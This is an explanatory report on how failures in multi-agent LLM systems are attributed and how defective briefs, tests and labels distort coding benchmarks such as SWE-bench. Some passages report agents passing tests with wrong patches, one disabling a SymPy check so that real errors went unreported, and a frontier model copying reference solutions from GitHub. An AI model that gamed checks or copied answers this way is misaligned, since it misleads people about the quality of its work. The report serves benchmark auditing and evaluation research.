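ChatDev's new prompts enforced the hierarchy of roles, so that only a senior agent could end a discussion. In its new structure, the work went back for revision until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the work had passed every review, or until the maximum number of rounds was reached. AG2's new prompt was better organised and included an instruction for the agents to verify their answer. Its new structure had a problem solver, a coder and a verifier, and only the verifier could end the conversation.

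The team tested ChatDev on ProgramDev, its own set of requests for small programs, and on HumanEval, a benchmark of short coding problems. It tested AG2 on GSM-Plus, a set of school mathematics problems with altered wording or numbers.

| System and benchmark | Original | Clearer prompts | New structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev on ProgramDev | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev on HumanEval | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
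| AG2 with GPT-4 on GSM-Plus | 84.75% | 89.75% | 85.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o on GSM-Plus | 84.25% | 89.0% | 88.83% |

ChatDev's large gains on ProgramDev, 9.4 and 15.6 percentage points, come from 32 tasks. It solved 8 of them at first, 11 with the new prompts and 13 with the new structure. If the new structure made no difference, two independent sets of 32 runs would still show at least this five-task gap about one time in five. The gains on HumanEval are under two points. The results for AG2's clearer prompts are more reliable because the team repeated those runs. With GPT-4, however, the new structure added less than a point, well within the variation between runs.

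In the repair experiments, ChatDev's user brief, b, stayed the same and the scaffold, part of a, changed. If the gains on ProgramDev are real, some of the failures depended on how the system was organised and could be prevented without a better request from the user. This supports Cemri and Pan's view that design matters. It counts against the popular reading, at least if "bad specifications" means users' instructions.

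If "specification" means the designer's instructions to the agents, the clearer prompts are a more direct test. They removed 3 of ChatDev's 24 failures on ProgramDev, or an eighth. In AG2, they removed about a third of the failures with GPT-4 and slightly less with GPT-4o. But AG2's prompt also asked for verification, so the test can't separate the effect of a clearer specification from the effect of an extra step.

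AG2's new prompt also told the agents what to do if a problem had no solution, which the old prompt did not. GSM-Plus includes problems with a necessary fact removed, and the expected response is to recognise that no answer is possible. An agent without that instruction may calculate a plausible answer and be marked wrong. Some of the gain may therefore come from stating a requirement that the grader already enforced, which would make the earlier failures on these problems specification errors in the strict sense. The scores alone don't show how many such failures there were.

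Neither change fixed most of the failures on ProgramDev. Even with the new structure, ChatDev failed 19 of the 32 tasks, and Cemri and Pan conclude that the failures need more complex solutions. The remaining failures could come from the model, deeper problems in the design, or the tasks.

### Tasks that nobody screened

Cemri and Pan list the sources of their tasks but don't report any screening for defects. The sources include ProgramDev, GSM-Plus and SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench that predates OpenAI's human annotation. OpenAI's annotators found defective tasks in the full benchmark, so some of the graded failures in a subset like this are probably false.

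None of MAST's 14 modes covers an overly strict test, a requirement missing from the user's brief, or a broken container. If a system's correct patch fails because it lacks an unstated function name, as in pylint-4551, an annotator can record only what the agents did. The log may well contain a repeated step or a skipped check, and that becomes the recorded failure. An incomplete brief can also make sound work look careless. For example, a system that fixed only the missing zero in sympy-18199 might receive the label for stopping too early.

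The shares in MAST therefore break down failures within the systems, assuming the tasks were fair. Readers can't use them to estimate how often the user's brief or the tests were at fault, because the annotators had no way to record such faults.

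## Finding the decisive error in a run

MAST describes the kinds of failure in a trajectory, but an engineer with a failed run also wants to know where it went wrong. In *automated failure attribution*, a program reads a failed trajectory and identifies which agent made the decisive mistake and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the problem and introduces a dataset for it, Who&When.

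### Two definitions of the decisive step

Zhang and colleagues define a decisive error by imagining a correction. Suppose agent i made a mistake at step t of a failed trajectory τ. We keep everything before step t, replace the mistaken action with a correct one, and let the later actions change accordingly. If Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, the mistake is decisive when

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ with step t corrected) = 0

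If a trajectory contains several decisive errors, the earliest one counts.

Which error counts as decisive depends heavily on how the later actions change after a correction. In the paper, they change "to ensure correctness". If every later action becomes correct, then correcting the first mistake makes the run succeed whenever the task is possible, even if that mistake did no harm. If the agents instead carry on as they normally would, they may make new mistakes, and the result depends partly on chance.

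*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the failure step in its dataset, TraceElephant, as the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails, and attributes responsibility to the agent that acted at that step.

The two definitions can lead to different answers about an ordinary mistake. Suppose the brief is to produce a file of customers sorted by surname. A planning agent tells a coding agent to sort them by customer number, and the coding agent does. A reviewing agent, whose job is to compare the file with the brief, approves it. Correcting the planner would have rescued the run, so the planner's step is decisive under the Who&When definition. Under TraceElephant's definition, the run was recoverable until the reviewer approved the file, so the reviewer is responsible. An engineer could use either answer, but accuracy scores on the two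 datasets aren't directly comparable.

### The Who&When dataset and its first results

Who&When contains 184 failed trajectories from 127 multi-agent systems. The systems are less varied than 127 separate designs would be, because a program called CaptainAgent assembled 126 of them, one team for each question. The other is Magentic-One, which people designed by hand. The questions come from GAIA and AssistantBench, two benchmarks that require agents to search the web and reason about what they find.

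Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the trajectories, or 27 minutes per trajectory. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed those until they agreed. The procedure did not include correcting a step and running the system again, so the labels are expert opinions about what a correction would have done. The annotation guide also departs from the definition by telling annotators to choose the most serious mistake, not the earliest decisive one, when several agents made mistakes.

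Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using GPT-4o to find the labelled agent and step. The figures below are averages over both kinds of system, with and without GPT-4o being given the correct answer to the question.

| Method | What the model reads | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | The whole trajectory | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step-by-step | One more step at a time, until it finds a mistake | 32.1% | 14.2% |
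| Binary search | A range of steps, which it repeatedly halves | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random choice | Nothing | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The paper's headline accuracies, 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the decisive step, come from different methods. Reading the whole run helps the model compare the agents, but the model then picks the step less accurately than chance.

Long trajectories were the hardest. Those from Magentic-One run to as many as 130 steps, and none of the three methods found the exact step in more than 9% of them. A combined method, which used the all-at-once method to choose the agent and then searched only that agent's steps, reached 12.3%. But an engineer may not need the exact step, and the all-at-once method came within five steps of it for 43% of Magentic-One's trajectories.

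The methods were more useful for finding which agent made the decisive error most often across runs. All three correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent. A developer could use this to decide which agent to improve first, although a method that always blamed that agent would have got the same result.

### Fuller records and newer models

An agent's output is hard to judge without knowing what the agent was told. Who&When records what each agent produced but not the full prompt and context it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that this omission prevents reliable attribution in at least 21% of Who&When cases.

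TraceElephant also records the inputs, the tool results and the software needed to rerun each system. It has 220 failed trajectories: 85 from CaptainAgent, 91 from Magentic-One and 44 from SWE-agent. SWE-agent is a scaffold for a single coding agent, so its labels name a component, such as the planner, instead of a separate agent. In the first round of labelling, the experts' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.72 for agents. For steps it was 0.64, just below the usual minimum of 0.67. They then discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed.

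The best method that only read the records was a GPT-4o agent that could open individual steps. When it also had the correct answer or the test results, it identified the responsible agent in 65.9% of cases and the step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, those figures fell to 54% and 17%.

Rerunning the system raised step accuracy to 33.3%. The judging model proposes up to three candidate errors. For each one, the method replays the run to that step, changes the agent's input to steer it away from the error, and checks the next three steps. Chen and colleagues explain that it doesn't continue to the end because many failures come from the system's design, and one correction may not be enough for success. The reruns therefore test whether an agent's behaviour improves over those three steps, not whether the step meets the definition. In any case, no finite number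 of reruns could prove that every continuation fails.

Newer models are much better at finding the step. In October 2026, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, reported these results on Who&When:

| Model | CaptainAgent teams: agent | CaptainAgent teams: step | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
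| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

In 2025, GPT-4o's best step accuracy with the three original methods was 25.5% for the CaptainAgent teams and 8.8% for Magentic-One. The comparison with the new results is rough, because the new percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 and 28 trajectories. If so, Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 in step accuracy on Magentic-One would be a single trajectory. The labels have also been public since 2025, so newer models may have seen some of them in training.

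Zheng and colleagues mainly tested whether models contain information about the failing step that doesn't appear in their answers. For each of seven small open models, they trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to recognise the labelled step. The probes found the step in 37% to 48% of the CaptainAgent trajectories, while the best prompt for each model found it in 11% to 24%. They then tried *grafting*, which identifies the parts of a model that attend to the failing step and feeds the step they select into the parts that write the answer. Grafting found the step in 22% to 38% of these trajectories.

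Zheng and colleagues call the difference between probes and prompted models a "knows-but-won't-say" gap. The gap may also exist because the probes learned from human labels and the prompted models did not. Chen and colleagues found that Magentic-One's failures cluster in the early steps, so a probe could do fairly well by learning which steps annotators usually blame. Training a probe on only the step number and the agent's name would show how much of the gap this explains.

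### When the brief can't lead to a pass

All these methods assume that some agent made a decisive error. That assumption fails if an agent can't satisfy the tests by following the brief. The example below follows from the two definitions, but neither paper reports it.

In the customer export example, the brief says only "sorted", but the hidden tests require the newest customers first. We assume that an action is "correct" if the brief and the code support it, and that a continuation is not feasible if it includes a lucky guess.

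| Step | Action | Would correcting this step make the run pass? | Could the run still pass after this step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The planner chooses surname order | No | No |
| 2 | The coder writes the export | No | No |
| 3 | The reviewer checks the file and submits it | No | No |

Because the tests were at fault, no correction to an agent's actions turns the failure into a success. Under the Who&When definition, the run therefore has no decisive error and no responsible agent. This is correct about the agents, but it doesn't reveal the problem with the tests.

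Every continuation already fails after step 1, so step 1 is the earliest such step under TraceElephant's definition, and the planner is responsible regardless of what it did. If the coder had acted first, the coder would be responsible instead.

The planner gets the blame because the formal definition numbers steps from 1. Failure was inevitable before any agent acted, but no step represents the brief and the tests. Adding a step 0 for them would fix this, because step 0 would then be the earliest point at which every continuation fails, and it belongs to no agent.

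Allowing lucky guesses changes both answers. If "correct" means whatever the tests accept, changing the planner's choice to newest-first makes the run pass, so the planner's step becomes decisive under the Who&When definition. If a later agent could guess the order, TraceElephant's failure step moves to step 3, where the reviewer submits the file and ends the last chance to guess. Neither the planner nor the reviewer has done anything wrong. But if the tests contradict each other, for example if one requires newest-first and another oldest-first, guessing can't help, and the table's results hold whether or not lucky guesses are allowed.

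Pass rates would handle both chance and impossible tasks better. Suppose we restart a run many times from the end of each step. In the sound task, where the brief specifies surname order, the pass rate might be 80% at the start, 30% after the planner's wrong instruction and 0% after the reviewer's approval (invented numbers). The drops show roughly how much each agent contributed to the failure. In the impossible task, the rate is 0% before step 1, so no agent lowers it. But a fair task that is too hard for the system would also start at 0%.

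### No label for a faulty task

Neither dataset lets an annotator answer that the task was at fault. On the Who&When form, annotators name one agent, one step and a reason. The guide instructs them to choose an agent even if none made an obvious mistake, and the all-at-once prompt gives the judging model the same instruction. A run with no decisive error is therefore still attributed to an agent.

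Zhang and colleagues describe how expert annotators sometimes visited websites to check whether the information was missing or the agent had failed to retrieve it. If the website no longer had the information, the fault was in the environment, but the annotator could record this only in the written reason that accompanied the name of an agent.

TraceElephant's labels also consist of a component and a step. Chen and colleagues list "mismatches between generated patches and test requirements" among the common signs of failure in SWE-agent. A mismatch can occur because the patch is wrong or because an overly strict test rejects a correct patch. In the experiments that give the judging model a reference answer, the reference for SWE-agent is the test result itself, so if the test wrongly rejects a patch, the model receives that result as ground truth.

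Neither paper reports screening its source tasks for defects. The makers of GAIA and AssistantBench may have checked their questions before release. TraceElephant's coding tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI's later audit of that benchmark found many defects that human screening had missed. Some of the 44 SWE-agent failures are therefore probably false, and their labels name a component that did nothing wrong. A judging model that correctly declined to name that component would be scored as incorrect.

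### Replacing an output and continuing the run

Some researchers have carried out the correction that the Who&When definition only imagines. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, present CanTest, which tests agents that follow spoken-style directions through simulated homes, such as "Walk from the kitchen to the living room". It divides each agent into four capabilities: perception, memory, planning and decision. The attribution works as follows:

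1. CanTest compares each capability's output with an expected output. For planning, this comes from an expert program that can see the whole map.
2. Where the two differ, it replaces the agent's output with the expected one, leaves the earlier steps unchanged and continues the run.
3. If the run now succeeds, the error caused the failure. If several errors pass this test, CanTest chooses the earliest.

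Such a correction provides much better evidence than an opinion about a log, because the simulator shows what happens after the correction.

In a separate check, Chen and colleagues repaired failures by supplying the expected outputs, and 81% to 97% of the runs then succeeded, depending on the agent and the capability. One would expect a figure near 100%, since CanTest attributes a failure to a capability only if correcting it makes the run succeed. Chen and colleagues don't explain the shortfall, which may come from chance differences between runs.

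The replacement can also hide a faulty brief. Suppose a home has two bedrooms and the agent is told only to go to "the bedroom". It chooses the wrong one, and the expert program, which is given the destination, supplies a route to the other. The run then succeeds and CanTest attributes the failure to planning, although the agent couldn't have known which bedroom was meant. To attribute the failure fairly, the replacement would have to use only information the agent could have obtained. A language model writes CanTest's instructions and is told to avoid ambiguity, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

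The method is also hard to apply elsewhere. It needs an expert that can supply the correct output at any step, and it assigns each failure to exactly one capability. A coding agent usually has many correct next steps, and nobody has a program that can supply one on demand.

### Rules that leave a cause undecided

An investigator can define causes in terms of recorded events instead of asking a model for its opinion. *RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots that search for and test objects in simulated kitchens. For each requirement that a failed run didn't meet, a program goes through a fixed list of rules and applies the first one that matches. The table shows the results for GPT-6 Astra's 384 failed runs.

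| Label | What the records show | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | The robot never uncovered something it needed to know | 43% |
| Wrong decision | The evidence appeared in its camera images, but it acted against it or ignored it | 23% |
| Execution failure | It chose a suitable action but carried it out badly, for example by dropping an object | 21% |
| Side effect | The action succeeded but disturbed something else | 13% |

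RoboQuest's "execution failure" is narrower than an execution error in the sense used so far, which would include all four labels.

Labelling each requirement separately avoids the need to choose one decisive error. If a robot never finds one object and drops another, half of that run's weight goes to missing evidence and half to execution failure. The rules are also easy to check. For example, evidence normally counts as seen if at least 150 of its pixels appeared, brightly enough, in an image the model received. The model may still have failed to detect it, so some "wrong decisions" may be failures of perception.

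If a robot tips a mug to read the label underneath and the balls inside roll onto the floor, it may not have foreseen the spill or it may have been clumsy. Liu and colleagues state that their data can't distinguish these causes, so the side-effect label describes only the damage. The Who&When guide would have required a choice between the two causes.

RoboQuest has no label for a faulty task either, but its tasks are more trustworthy. Its instructions deliberately leave out information that the robot can discover by exploring. Scripted programs also completed 500 examples of each of the ten tasks, though they had access to the hidden information and worked on different examples from those in the evaluation. Their success shows that each kind of task is possible, but it doesn't show that every evaluated example was fair.

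## Why noisy briefs, tests and labels limit attribution

Investigators who search for the decisive error in a run assume that the task was fair. Auditors can check this, but the tests, the agents' passing results and the auditors' own labels all contain mistakes.

### Three explanations for one pass rate

Suppose an agent fails 20% of a benchmark's tasks. As before, d is the share of tasks that are defective and c is the share of sound tasks that the agent solves. If the agent always fails defective tasks, its failure rate is

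1 − (1 − d)c

Many pairs of values give 20%. In a benchmark of 100 tasks, three of them are:

| Defective tasks (d) | Sound tasks solved (c) | Failures on defective tasks | Execution errors on sound tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 0 | 20 |
| 10% | 89% | 10 | 10 |
| 20% | 100% | 20 | 0 |

The score is 80% in every row, but the agent is at fault for all of its failures in the first row and possibly none in the last. In statistical terms, d and c are not *identifiable* from the pass rate. A larger benchmark would measure the 20% failure rate more precisely but still wouldn't show which row is correct.

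Other observations can narrow the range. The table shows a hypothetical investigation of the 20 failed tasks, in which each step adds to the ones above it.

| Further observation | Possible number of defective tasks | Sound tasks solved in the original run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–20 | 80–100% |
| The same agent passes 5 of the 20 when it tries again | 0–15 | 80–94% |
| A different agent passes 4 more | 0–11 | 80–90% |
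| An engineer who has only the brief passes 6 more | 0–5 | 80–84% |
| The reference solution fails on 3 of the last 5 | 3–5 | 82–84% |

Repeated runs, other agents and human trials can only reduce the upper limit on failures caused by specification error. A pass shows that the task is passable, but another failure could come from either specification error or execution error. The reference solution can raise the lower limit, because if a solution that people have verified as correct fails, something in the task must be broken.

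Dan and colleagues use the evidence from several agents in this way. Each of the 642 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2 is solved by at least one frontier model, which they take as independent confirmation that every task is solvable. But a solvable task can still be unfair, for example if the brief has two reasonable readings and the tests accept only one. The ranges in the table therefore apply only to impossible tasks, and the number of unfair tasks could be higher.

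The table also assumes that a pass means correct work. Let s be the share of tasks on which the agent's work is correct, α the share of correct work that the grader fails, and β the share of incorrect work that it passes. The pass rate is then

s(1 − α) + (1 − s)β

A perfect agent could have a pass rate of 80% if the grader wrongly fails a fifth of its work (s = 100%, α = 20%, β = 0). An agent that is right on only 60% of tasks could have the same pass rate if the grader passes half of its incorrect work (s = 60%, α = 0, β = 50%). False failures lower the score and false passes raise it, so when both are possible, the agent could be better or worse than its score.

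### How many passes are wrong

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for false passes by adding tests to SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o wrote the tests, and the team ran them on the reference solution and the patches that had passed the old tests. If a patch and the reference solution gave different results, two of the researchers examined the difference by hand.

One of the tasks they found comes from seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts. The issue asks for a curve-fitting function to handle missing data in its two inputs, x and y. The original test has missing values in both. An agent from IBM wrote code that removes the missing values from each input separately and raises an error if the two then have different lengths. This code passes the original test but fails when only x has a missing value.

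The new tests exposed inadequate testing in 36 tasks, 26 of them in SWE-bench Verified. Yu and colleagues also repaired the grading software, which had misread test names in the logs of more than half of the tasks. They found 345 wrong patches that SWE-bench had graded as correct, 169 of them in SWE-bench Verified. The software repair exposed 79 of those 169, nearly half, and the new tests exposed 92, with a small overlap.

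The effect on any one score was modest. The leading agent on SWE-bench Verified dropped from 55.0% to 53.6%, which put it level with the second-place agent. But the method requires a passing patch to compare with the reference solution, so it could not cover the 18% of tasks that no agent had solved.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) studied 877 passing patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. When the researchers also ran each project's other test files, 68 patches (7.8%) failed tests that the reference solution passed.

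They then had a language model write tests designed to pass on one patch and fail on the other, and ran each test 20 times on both patches to exclude unstable ones. The tests revealed different behaviour in 260 patches, or 29.6%. In one SymPy task, the program reported imaginary coordinates when there were none. The agent switched the check off in the affected mode, so the program also stopped reporting real mistakes.

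A difference from the reference solution isn't necessarily an error, so Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51, because the issues didn't specify the behaviour that differed. One of those 51 patches lets users save a matplotlib figure to a file, as the issue asks, but when they load the figure again, a component called the canvas is missing. The reference solution keeps the canvas available, but the issue doesn't specify whether it should be.

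From the 22 clear errors and the wider test run, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0% of passing patches are wrong. Counting these patches as passes raises the agents' scores by an average of 6.4 percentage points (6.2 in the paper's abstract). The estimate counts no undecided patch as wrong, and if all of them were, the figure would be about 31%. By the standard that benchmarks use, a brief that doesn't mention the canvas allows either behaviour, so the lower figure is appropriate for a score. A maintainer who cares about the canvas might prefer the higher one. A vague brief therefore makes false passes as hard to count as false failures.

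Two later projects found more wrong patches with stronger tests. *Probe to Generate* (2026) reduced the scores of ten leading agents by 4.2 to 9.0 percentage points, and its tests mostly caught different patches than Yu and colleagues' tests did. *SWE-ABS* (2026) generates wrong patches that pass the existing tests and then adds tests to catch them. According to Jarmak, the added tests reduced the top score on SWE-bench Verified from 78.8% to 62.2%.

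Some of the larger drop may come from unfair tests rather than better detection of incorrect patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the team behind SWE-ABS checked all 500 tasks and found 53 whose new tests depended on particular behaviour of the reference solution. The team revised or removed those tests before the main evaluation, which rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches. Any unfair tests it missed would have rejected correct patches, and the size of the drop alone doesn't show how often this happened.

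### Passes from memory

GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, including django-14725. The tests for this task require a new parameter, edit_only, which is not an explicit requirement in the brief. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django, a framework for building websites, had introduced this parameter in about version 4.1, and it expected the hidden tests to check the new behaviour.

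GPT-5.2 passed by recalling Django's history, so its pass doesn't show that the brief was adequate. An auditor who read only GPT-5.2's failures would never open this task. Comparing agents would make matters worse, because if another model wrote a sensible solution without edit_only and failed, GPT-5.2's pass would seem to show that the brief contained enough information and that the other model was at fault. In the invented investigation, the step that checks whether a different agent passes the task would wrongly clear the task if that agent had remembered the solution.

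A human trial doesn't completely avoid the problem, since an engineer who uses Django every day may remember the parameter too. It is safer to choose someone who doesn't know the project's later versions, and to ask how they arrived at any detail that isn't in the brief.

Agents can also find a solution during the run. Before they closed off the network, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub in 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. They also describe SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of the same benchmark. When its makers blocked such leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 failures became passes. Chance would produce changes in both directions, so it probably explains only a small part of the 186. Blocking the network can't remove what a model learned in training,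 and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that memorised fixes could still affect their scores.

### Experts and finished work

Investigators often treat an expert's opinion as the truth when they judge tests. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how consistent such opinions are. It asked four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified to review patches without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted years earlier.

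Maintainers would not have merged about half of the agents' passing patches, even after METR adjusted for how strictly they judge human work. The share of false passes may be lower, because maintainers also reject patches for poor style, which neither the brief nor the tests cover.

METR also had the maintainers review 31 patches that the tests had rejected, from 27 tasks. They found valid work in only one task (3.7%). OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark had found material defects in 59.4% of 138 tasks, but it assessed whether each task was defective, while METR assessed whether particular rejected patches were good enough to merge. OpenAI also looked only at tasks that a strong model had not solved consistently, and defects are probably more common among these.

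METR's figure is also uncertain. One task in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%, and maintainers who reject a third of accepted human patches will probably reject some valid patches from agents.

### Four counts for the same 731 tasks

Three groups have examined the public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro and published four very different counts.

| Review | Tasks | Share of 731 | What the number counts |
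|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agent-assisted | 200 | 27.4% | Tasks that a researcher judged broken, with help from AI agents |
| OpenAI, engineers | 249 | 34.1% | Tasks that human reviewers judged broken |
| Dan and colleagues, at Scale AI and Reflection AI | 480 | 65.7% | Tasks that the team repaired or removed for any reason |
| SWE-Bench Pro Verified | 102 | 14.0% | Tasks that its makers refined |

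The count of 102 is low because its makers did not audit every task. They started from problems that users had reported and from outside audits, including OpenAI's. The count covers only repairs to known problems, so it is not an estimate of how many defects exist.

The count of 480 tasks is high because it includes many cases that OpenAI did not count, mainly faults in the grading software or the environment, which fall outside OpenAI's four main categories. Excluding those faults, leaked solutions and miscellaneous cases leaves 190 tasks.

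A comparison of tasks that can fail correct work should also exclude tests that check too little, which reduces OpenAI's two counts to roughly 170 and 180. Dan and colleagues' count falls to 156, but their category for inadequate tests includes some that are too strict, so the comparable number is between 156 and 190. The gap has shrunk from hundreds of tasks to a few dozen, which suggests that different criteria explain most of the original gap.

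Two reviews can count similar numbers of broken tasks without choosing the same ones. OpenAI's two reviews both worked from a list of 286 suspect tasks, and one judged 200 broken while the other judged 249 broken. Between 163 (200 + 249 − 286) and 200 tasks must be on both lists of broken tasks, so the reviews reached different verdicts on between 49 and 123 tasks. A developer who wants to know whether a particular task is broken could get a different answer from each review, even if both give a good estimate for the whole benchmark.

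The number of tasks counted as broken also depends on the threshold. "Not broken" was not the engineers' most common label for any of the 286 tasks, but OpenAI counts only 249 of them as broken. The other 37 presumably had problems that were too minor or too disputed to count.

Dan and colleagues' own number depends on a similar judgment. Of the 119 briefs they repaired for an unstated requirement, 25 came from complaints that their engineers had upheld and 94 from the final review. Most of the repairs are short additions, such as an exact value or the order of some items. Reviewers who thought an engineer could infer some of those details from the code would count fewer defects.

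### Correcting for an imperfect auditor

If an auditor's error rates are known, simple arithmetic can correct the total. *Sensitivity* is the share of defective tasks that the auditor flags, which is the same as recall. *Specificity* is the share of sound tasks that it leaves unflagged. The flagged tasks are a mixture of real defects and false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

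Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade answers.

Suppose an auditor flags 240 of 1,000 tasks as defective, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The true defect rate is (0.24 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.14 / 0.70, or 20%. At that rate, the 200 defective tasks would produce 160 correct flags and the 800 sound ones would produce 80 false alarms, for a total of 240.

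The corrected total doesn't show which flags are right. In this example, a third of the flagged tasks are sound, and 40 defective tasks have no flag. Someone investigating a single failure on a flagged task knows only that the task has a two in three chance of being defective.

The result also depends heavily on the error rates. In Buchanan and colleagues' check of 34 tasks from Harbor-Index, the auditing agents wrongly flagged about 2 of 19 sound tasks, a specificity of 89%. With so few tasks, the true specificity could be anywhere from about 67% to 99%. At 99%, the true defect rate in the example would be about 29%. At 67%, the formula would give a negative number, so false alarms alone could account for all the flags. An auditor with a calibration set this small could therefore defend almost any defect rate from zero to 29%.

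*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes two conditions that make the correction unreliable. The first is a small denominator. The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, measures how well the auditor distinguishes defective tasks from sound ones. When it is small, the formula magnifies every error, and the variance of the estimate grows with the inverse square of the denominator. The correction can also introduce bias if the auditor's error rates were estimated on different material from the tasks being audited. For example, an auditor's specificity on short Python repairs may not hold for a benchmark of medical questions.

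### Annotators of unknown reliability

Measuring sensitivity and specificity requires some tasks whose true status is known, but that status usually comes from other reviewers, who also make mistakes. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate the true labels and the reviewers' error rates together. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), they wanted to recover patients' true responses from recorded answers.

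In their model, every task has a true label that nobody sees. Each annotator has fixed probabilities of answering "defective" when the task is defective and when it is sound. Once the true label is given, the annotators' answers are independent of one another. *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of videos that annotators labelled for viewers' engagement, sets out the usual procedure:

1. Use the annotators' labels to estimate the most likely correct label for each item.
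2. Compare every annotator with these estimates to calculate their error rates.
3. Estimate the labels again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a stopping rule is met, such as a set number of rounds.

A model that weights labels by each annotator's accuracy can overturn a majority. Suppose 20% of tasks are defective. Annotator A has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, while B and C each have a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 70%. A labels a task defective, and B and C label it sound. The odds that it is defective start at 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. A's label multiplies them by 0.90/0.05 = 18, and B's and C's labels each multiply them by 0.40/0.70 = 0.57. The final odds are about 1.5, a probability of roughly 60%, so the model classifies the task as defective.

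Estimating the share of defective tasks and each annotator's two error rates from the labels alone requires at least three annotators. Two annotators' labels can form four patterns, but only three of the pattern frequencies are independent because all four must add up to 100%. With five unknowns, many combinations would fit, as with the pass rate. With three annotators, there are seven independent frequencies and seven unknowns. If annotators also tend to make the same mistakes, each such tendency adds an unknown, and three annotators are no longer enough.

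The standard model for aggregating labels assumes that annotators don't share errors. It judges annotators by how well they agree with their peers, which *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls "a popularity contest for labels". If annotators do share an error, the model can choose the wrong label.

Suppose four annotators check 100 tasks, 20 of which are defective. In ten of the 20, the tests import a function whose name the brief doesn't mention. Annotator A catches all 20 defects. B, C and D don't read the import lines, so they miss those ten and catch the rest. A majority vote identifies only ten defects. So does the Dawid and Skene model, which also estimates that B, C and D are perfect and that A raised ten false alarms.

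The model reaches this conclusion because it assumes that annotators err independently. If A is right, the other three have a sensitivity of only 50%. The chance that three independent annotators with that sensitivity would all agree on every one of the 20 defective tasks is 0.25²⁰, or about one in a trillion. The model therefore assigns a higher probability to A being wrong. Adding more annotators who skip the import lines would raise that probability further.

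Language models share many of their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, which would be expected to happen less than once if their errors were independent.

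Kohli converts the shared errors into an effective number of votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel is equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. It was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The Dawid and Skene model and weighted voting closed at most 11% of such gaps between actual accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges.

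These judgments were about sentences, and auditors of code may share fewer errors because they can run tests. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer, so replacing every auditor with the best available model could make their mistakes more alike. It is better to add a check that can fail for different reasons, such as running the reference solution or having an engineer work from the brief.

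### Reviewing only the failures

Many audits begin with failed runs. Reviewers overturn the false failures they find and leave the passes alone, so the agent's score can rise but not fall.

Suppose an agent passes 80 of 100 tasks, but six of its 20 failures and nine of its 80 passes are false. Its work is correct on 80 + 6 − 9 = 77 tasks, so its score is three points too high. If reviewers correct all six false failures but don't check the passes, the score rises to 86, which is nine points too high. Every correction is right, but the score becomes less accurate because the false failures had been offsetting some of the false passes.

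The review can also favour one agent over another. If reviewers read only the leading agent's failures, they will repair the defects that affected that agent and may miss those that affected other agents. Studies that check only passes have the opposite bias, because the stronger tests from Yu and colleagues and SWE-ABS can only lower a score when researchers apply them only to patches that passed.

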